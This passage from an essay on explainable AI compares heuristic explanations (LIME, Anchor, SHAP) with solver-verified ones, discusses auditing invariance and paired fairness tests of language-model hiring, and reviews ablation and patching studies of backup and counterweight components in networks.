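| Invertebrate | Does it have a backbone? | −0.055 | −0.055 |
| Mammal | Does it give milk? | −0.054 | −0.054 |
| Reptile | Is it venomous? | **0.029** | −0.044 |

Anchor's explanation was that the pit viper is classified as a reptile because it has no hair, milk, teeth or fins. In the dataset, a toad has none of these either, but the model classifies it as an amphibian.

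The model distinguishes the two animals by tail and venom. Anchor's rule omits both and includes hair and teeth, which the model never uses. A solver found six facts that guarantee the prediction "reptile": no feathers, no milk, a backbone, no fins, no legs and a tail. Venom is not among them, and with those six facts fixed, even a non-venomous snake scores −0.044 for reptile, higher than its score for any other class.

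Asher and colleagues' diagnosis fits LIME better than Anchor. LIME describes what happens to the prediction when the instance changes slightly, much as a counterfactual does. Anchor fixes the listed values and lets the others vary, as a deductive explanation does, but gives a high probability instead of a guarantee. The facts missing from its rule about the pit viper are premises for the prediction the model actually made, not background conditions for some other outcome. A user who reads either method's output as a proof will be wrong.

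Ignatiev and colleagues measured how often this happens. They trained boosted trees on five public datasets, with 50 trees per class, and explained every distinct row. For each explanation, a single solver query determined whether any possible case had the listed values but a different class. *Towards Trustable Explainable AI* (Ignatiev, 2020) reports the results, including those for SHAP. The table shows the share of explanations for which the solver found a counterexample.

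| Dataset | LIME | Anchor | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (census income) | 61.3% | 80.5% | 70.7% |
| Lending | 24.0% | 3.0% | 17.0% |
| Recidivism | 94.1% | 99.4% | 85.9% |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 71.9% | 84.4% | 60.4% |
| German credit | 85.3% | 99.7% | 63.0% |

LIME requires the user to set how many features it lists. The researchers set this number to the length of an explanation they had already proved sufficient for the prediction, but the features LIME picked were still usually not sufficient.

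The lending data is the exception, probably because so few features are needed there to guarantee a prediction. Guaranteed explanations averaged 1.4 features on that dataset, and Anchor's rules averaged 1.3. On German credit, the averages were 9.0 and 2.2.

Checking an explanation took less than 0.2 seconds on average for four of the datasets and 1.3 seconds for German credit. If an explanation fails the check, the same software can repair it by looking for a guaranteed explanation that keeps as many of the original features as possible. This took about eight seconds on German credit. Users of models of this kind can therefore check a heuristic explanation instead of taking it on trust.

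### What the programs promised

Defenders of these programs can reply that they never promised a guarantee. *Nothing Else Matters* (2016), an early paper on anchors, defines the precision of a rule A as the share of matching cases that get the same class c:

$$\text{precision}(A) = \Pr_{z \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[\kappa(z) = c \ \big|\ z \text{ satisfies } A\big]$$

Here 𝒟 is the distribution that the cases come from. The method looks for the shortest rule whose precision is above a chosen level. It estimates the precision by sampling, so the rule is very likely, but not certain, to reach that level. A single counterexample, such as the toad, doesn't refute such a rule. Ignatiev concedes that the high error rates depend on the assumption that an explanation must hold over the entire feature space to be trustworthy.

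A rule's precision depends heavily on the choice of distribution 𝒟. In the toy bank, the rule "high income brings approval" has a precision of 50% if all combinations are equally likely, but 99% if only one high earner in a hundred has a fraud conviction.

Narodytska, Shrotri and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing Heuristic Machine Learning Explanations with Model Counting*, tested Anchor against its own weaker standard. They trained small neural networks whose weights are all +1 or −1, because a logical formula can represent such a network exactly. They then used a program to estimate how many inputs match a rule and how many of those get the predicted class. For 300 inputs from each of three datasets, Anchor reported an average precision of about 99%. The estimated precision was lower by 13 percentage points on lending, 25 on recidivism and 34 on the census data. The gaps shrank to 8, 21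 and 20 points when they counted only inputs that differed from the original in at most half of the remaining features.

These counts treat every combination as equally likely, so part of the gap may come from the choice of 𝒟 rather than from poor estimates. *Provably Precise, Succinct and Efficient Explanations for Decision Trees* (2022) tested both a uniform distribution and one based on the data. Anchor's rules were not both precise and short under either distribution, and they often included features that the tree had not used to make the prediction. The paper's own method, which computes precision exactly, still kept most explanations to about the seven items that people can handle at once. The defence therefore answers the objection that Anchor's rules fail as proofs, but it doesn't account for the rules that are also poor estimates.

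SHAP needs a separate defence because it gives each feature a score instead of stating a rule. The toy bank approves 37.5% of all possible applicants. As we fix our applicant's actual values one at a time, the approval rate among the remaining cases can change. A feature's exact Shapley value is the average change from fixing it, taken over every possible order. Her low income and her sex each get −0.29, her clean record gets +0.21 and her car gets 0. Apart from rounding, these scores add up to the fall in the approval rate from 37.5% to zero once all her values are fixed.

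The score for the clean record is correct, since a clean record raises an applicant's chances on average. But someone who judges importance by the size of the score would rank her record not far behind her income, even though the bank would have refused her whatever her record was. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) explains that this mismatch arises because a Shapley value averages the classifier's output over the features that are still free, while a deductive explanation depends only on whether the class can change.

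*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) works through examples with truth tables, which are practical only for a few features. A follow-up, *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023), also reports misleading rankings in publicly available classifiers. "Refutation" seems too strong, because the scores are a sound answer to a different question. The applicant's counterfactual about income gives no hint that the bank takes her record into account, but her scores do.

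### What a failed search proves

Auditors often want to verify a claim of invariance, such as "the bank's decisions never depend on sex". If P is the operation that changes an applicant's sex and nothing else, the claim is

$$\forall x \in \mathbb{F}:\quad \kappa(x) = \kappa(P(x))$$

One counterfactual is enough to disprove the claim that a bank's decisions don't depend on sex. For example, the bank might refuse a woman when it would have approved a man whose data were otherwise the same.

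Failing to find such a counterfactual doesn't prove the claim. The toy bank's sixteen possible applicants form eight pairs that differ only in sex, and the decision differs in two of them, both with a low income and a clean record. An auditor who tests only high earners will never find a difference, and one who draws ten pairs at random has a 6% chance of missing it. In a real model, the dependence may be confined to a very small part of the feature space. If it affects one pair in a million, an auditor who tests 10,000 random pairs has a 99% chance of missing it.

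If 3,000 randomly drawn pairs show no difference, the auditor can still be 95% confident that sex changes fewer than about one decision in a thousand among people like those sampled. That may be enough for many purposes, but it doesn't show that the model ignores sex, and it doesn't cover a different group of applicants.

Proving a claim requires searching the whole region it covers. For the claim about sex, a solver can put two copies of the classifier into one formula, one for the applicant and one for the applicant with the sex changed, and look for an input on which they disagree. Finding one disproves the claim, and showing that none exists proves it. The solver may also run out of time and leave the claim undecided. Ordinary counterfactual software can disprove the claim but can't prove it, because it samples the space or follows a slope through it. When it finds no counterfactual,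 one may still exist. Slack and colleagues' manipulated networks, for example, had near counterfactuals that the auditor's search didn't reach.

A deductive explanation proves something only about the cases it covers. The explanation for the low-income woman with a fraud conviction is {F}, so neither sex nor income affects the decision for anyone with a conviction. This rules out sex discrimination in eight of the sixteen possible cases, but not in the other eight, where it occurs.

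A robustness certificate covers a region with a different shape. It guarantees that every input close enough to a particular data point v gets the same class:

$$\forall x \in \mathbb{F}:\quad d(x, v) \leq \varepsilon \ \rightarrow\ \kappa(x) = \kappa(v)$$

This means that no counterfactual lies within distance ε. An exact search for the nearest counterfactual therefore also yields a certificate. For the woman with the conviction, no single change leads to approval but two changes do, so her refusal is certified only for one change. If a heuristic search finds a counterfactual, it shows only that the certified radius must be smaller than the distance to that counterfactual.

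Certificates with a small radius are of little use for detecting discrimination. If every feature runs from 0 to 1, changing a person's sex changes that feature by the maximum amount. An auditor can instead ask a verifier to check a region in which sex may take either value and the other features stay within narrow ranges.

Such searches can cover the whole feature space for boosted trees of ordinary size, but usually only the area around an instance for neural networks. They still can't handle state-of-the-art networks, so auditors can only test those models.

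### Paired tests of language models

A language model can also act as a classifier. For example, an employer can give it a job description and a CV and ask whether to interview the candidate. Auditors check such a system with paired tests, in which they submit the same CV under two different names and compare the answers.

Here "everything else staying the same" covers the whole prompt, including the instructions and the description of the employer. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that the result can depend on that surrounding text. Earlier studies had suggested that a simple instruction not to discriminate could remove bias in controlled tests. Karvonen and Marks added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, a description of its culture from its careers page, and an instruction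 to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12%, favouring Black candidates over white ones and women over men, in both open models and commercial ones such as GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet.

The controlled tests were right about the prompts they used. But nobody reading them would have guessed that the results depended on a paragraph about company culture, since it contains no information about the candidate. Companies have since replaced these models, so the figures are out of date, but a paired test of a newer model still covers only the contexts in which somebody ran it.

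Swapping the name can also miss bias because the models inferred race and sex from subtler clues, such as the college a candidate had attended. If the auditor changes the name but not the college, the two may suggest different races or sexes, and the test measures only the effect of the name. The bias was not visible in the models' written reasoning either.

Researchers can also ask a language model what change to its input would have changed its answer, then give it the altered input to check whether the answer changes. Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025) found in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* that models sometimes struggled to produce a counterfactual. When they did produce one, their prediction for the altered input often contradicted it.

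Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, tested whether the changes were also as small as possible. When they simply asked for a counterfactual, the models usually gave changes that worked but were far larger than necessary. When they asked for the smallest change, the models usually gave changes too small to alter the prediction. Suppose an applicant earning £30,000 would need £45,000 to be approved. The first kind of answer might tell her that £1 million would have been enough, which is true but teaches her very little. The second kind might tell her that £31,000 would have been enough, which is false. A company that shows customers such explanations can catch the false ones by running the model again on the altered input.

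### Switching off parts of a network

Karvonen and Marks reduced the differences in interview rates to below 2.5% by changing the models' internal activations, the numbers that a network computes on the way to its output. They found directions in those activations that correlate with race and sex, and neutralised them. Researchers also use such interventions to find out how a network works. They may switch a part off (ablation), or replace its activation with the one it has on another input (patching), and see whether the output changes. Each experiment tests the counterfactual that the output would have been different if that part had been different.

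If changing one part changes the output, that part mattered, but a part may have helped produce the output even if changing it alone makes no difference. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) gives the example of a bank that refuses Alice a loan because she is a woman and never checks her credit, which is also too poor for a loan. If she had been a man, the bank would have checked her credit and refused her anyway, and if her credit had been better, it would still have refused her because of her gender. Neither change alone reverses the decision, so testing them one at a time finds no cause, even though the bank refused her because of her gender. Halpern's definition of a cause also correctly identifies her gender as a cause, if one holds fixed the fact that no credit check took place.

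Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that the same thing happens inside neural networks. Alice's case is an example of preemption, in which one cause acts and keeps another from acting. In other cases, two causes act at the same time and either alone would be enough. Mueller follows philosophers in calling this overdetermination, but Asher and colleagues use that word for nearly the opposite situation, in which each of several changes would reverse the outcome. "Redundant causes" is a clearer term for Mueller's case, where no single change reverses the outcome.

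A well-studied example of preemption comes from GPT-2 small, an early language model. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", it continues with "Mary". Three of its attention heads, parts that move information from one word to another, help to write the name. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that the model normally scores "Mary" 2.57 higher than "John". Removing all three heads changes this margin by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the backups as well does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the effects of removing each head separately.

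Mueller expected simple ablation to find the main part in such cases and miss only the backup. But in GPT-2 small, removing all three main heads has so little effect that even they appear to do almost nothing.

Testing heads one at a time in the intact model may never reveal the backups. Gong and colleagues prove that a completely dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant part on every such measurement. Their method measures the effect of removing each head twice, once with the three main heads in place and once without them, and ranks the heads by how much the effect grows. A real backup outranked a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that uses only the intact model. When they instead removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the figure fell to 40%, which is worse than chance. The method works only if the researcher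 already knows which main parts to remove.

### Backups or counterweights?

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, think most such parts are active all along and counteract the main part, rather than switching on when it fails. Suppose the main part adds 3 to the score for the right answer and another part, reacting to it, subtracts 1, for a total of 2. Removing the main part takes away the 3 but also stops the subtraction, so the score drops by only 2. The smaller drop makes it look as though another part switched on to help.

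To tell the two accounts apart, they varied the strength of the main signal gradually in four language models that were judging whether statements are true. At a dose λ of 1 the signal is normal, at 0 it no longer distinguishes true from false, and at −1 it has the value for the opposite answer. A backup that switches on should show no change at first and then a jump. Instead, the contribution of a typical part r followed a straight line:

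$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\,\lambda$$

own<sub>r</sub> is what the part contributes when λ is 0, and γ<sub>r</sub> is how strongly it responds to the main signal. Of the 81 internal directions they tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those 68 were counterweights, meaning their slope was negative. Lines fitted to three doses predicted the contribution at intermediate doses with a median error of 9% of its range.

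The two accounts may be more similar than they look. If own<sub>r</sub> is 2 and γ<sub>r</sub> is −2, the part contributes nothing at the normal dose and 2 when the signal is gone. A researcher who measured only those two points would call it a dormant backup. Ahmad and colleagues also tested GPT-2 small on the task with Mary and John. Seven of the ten heads they could reach followed the line, and all seven were counterweights. However, they picked the directions in the larger models because their effects on words for truth and falsity were easy to read, so the proportion of counterweights may not be typical. The straight line also holds only for signals between the two natural values. On either account, removing the main part makes it look less important than it was.

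### Removing parts and restoring them

A researcher can remove a part from a working network, or start with a run on a corrupted input, which gives the wrong answer, and restore one part at a time to its normal activation. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) shows that the two procedures miss different things.

| How two parts produce the effect | Remove one from a normal run | Restore one in a corrupted run |
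|---|---|---|
| Either is enough (OR) | No change | Effect returns |
| Both are needed (AND) | Effect disappears | No change |
| Their contributions add up | Effect weakens | Effect partly returns |

The toy bank has a case like the first row. The bank would refuse the low-income woman with a fraud conviction for her conviction alone, or for her income and sex together, so clearing only her record would not change the decision.

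Researchers who run both procedures can also sort the parts by how they combine. Parts that only removal detects belong to an AND, parts that only restoration detects belong to an OR, and the effects of parts that both detect add up. Chen and colleagues found that the ORs in language models typically link several backup routes for the same function. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) constructs an extreme case in which patching any single part produces the effect and removing any single part makes no difference, so a researcher would call every part decisive after only patching, or irrelevant after only removing.

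Mueller, who also recommends using both kinds of intervention, considers two objections. The first is that missing a few parts is acceptable if it keeps the search manageable. Mueller replies that networks may encode some kinds of information more redundantly than others, so the search could consistently miss the same kinds. The second is that effects in a network are matters of degree, so even a redundant part should show a small effect. But researchers normally discard effects below a threshold, so they could still miss such a part. Mueller also admits that nobody had yet demonstrated truly redundant causes acting at the same time in a large language model, and that contributions usually add up.

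### How much of a group matters

Researchers often intervene on a group of neurons at once. The company Goodfire found 18 neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B whose removal changed its answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba". Removing 18 random neurons made little difference. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, examined how much one can conclude from such a result, using smaller models and groups of 12 neurons. A group of 12 has only 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz could test them all.

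The effect of changing neurons can depend heavily on the replacement value. In an experiment on questions about capital cities, Yavuz set 12 selected neurons to zero, which cut the model's margin for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But giving the 12 neurons the values they have on other capital questions barely changed the answer. These neurons are almost constant across the questions, and the model relies on that constant, so the effect of zeroing them does not show that they hold information about the city. The counterfactual "Had these neurons been at zero, the model's margin for Paris would have been smaller" is true, but it describes a state that the network hardly ever enters.

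For questions like the *Lion King* riddle, Yavuz patched in activations from a simpler question whose answer is the intermediate step, Simba. This flipped the preferred answer in 28 of 32 cases across three models. Patching the full group of neurons was rarely necessary. For the riddle itself, four neurons were enough in one model, seven in another and eight in the third. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets of the group with no neurons in common could each flip the answer.

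These 17 cases are overdetermined in Asher and colleagues' sense, so they aren't the redundant causes Mueller was looking for. They do show that "these neurons changed the answer" can be true of several groups of neurons, so a researcher who reports the first group found is like a bank that reports the first counterfactual found. Such alternatives were more common when the model was less sure of its answer, although Yavuz chose the cutoff after seeing some of the data.

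*Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that redundant causes complicate this kind of research in practice but are no barrier in principle, since every science that intervenes on complex systems has to deal with them. That seems right, but the practical problem is severe. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which form 10,296 pairs, and a program could test every pair. But the number of possible subsets has 44 digits, and current models have far more parts, so nobody can rule out a hidden backup by trying every combination. Even a complete table of subsets would describe only the question it was computed for, and the results may not carry over to others. In Yavuz's experiments, the neurons selected on capital cities had nearly the same effect on new capital questions. The groups selected for the riddle and similar questions still worked when the same question was reworded,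 but had much weaker effects on other questions.
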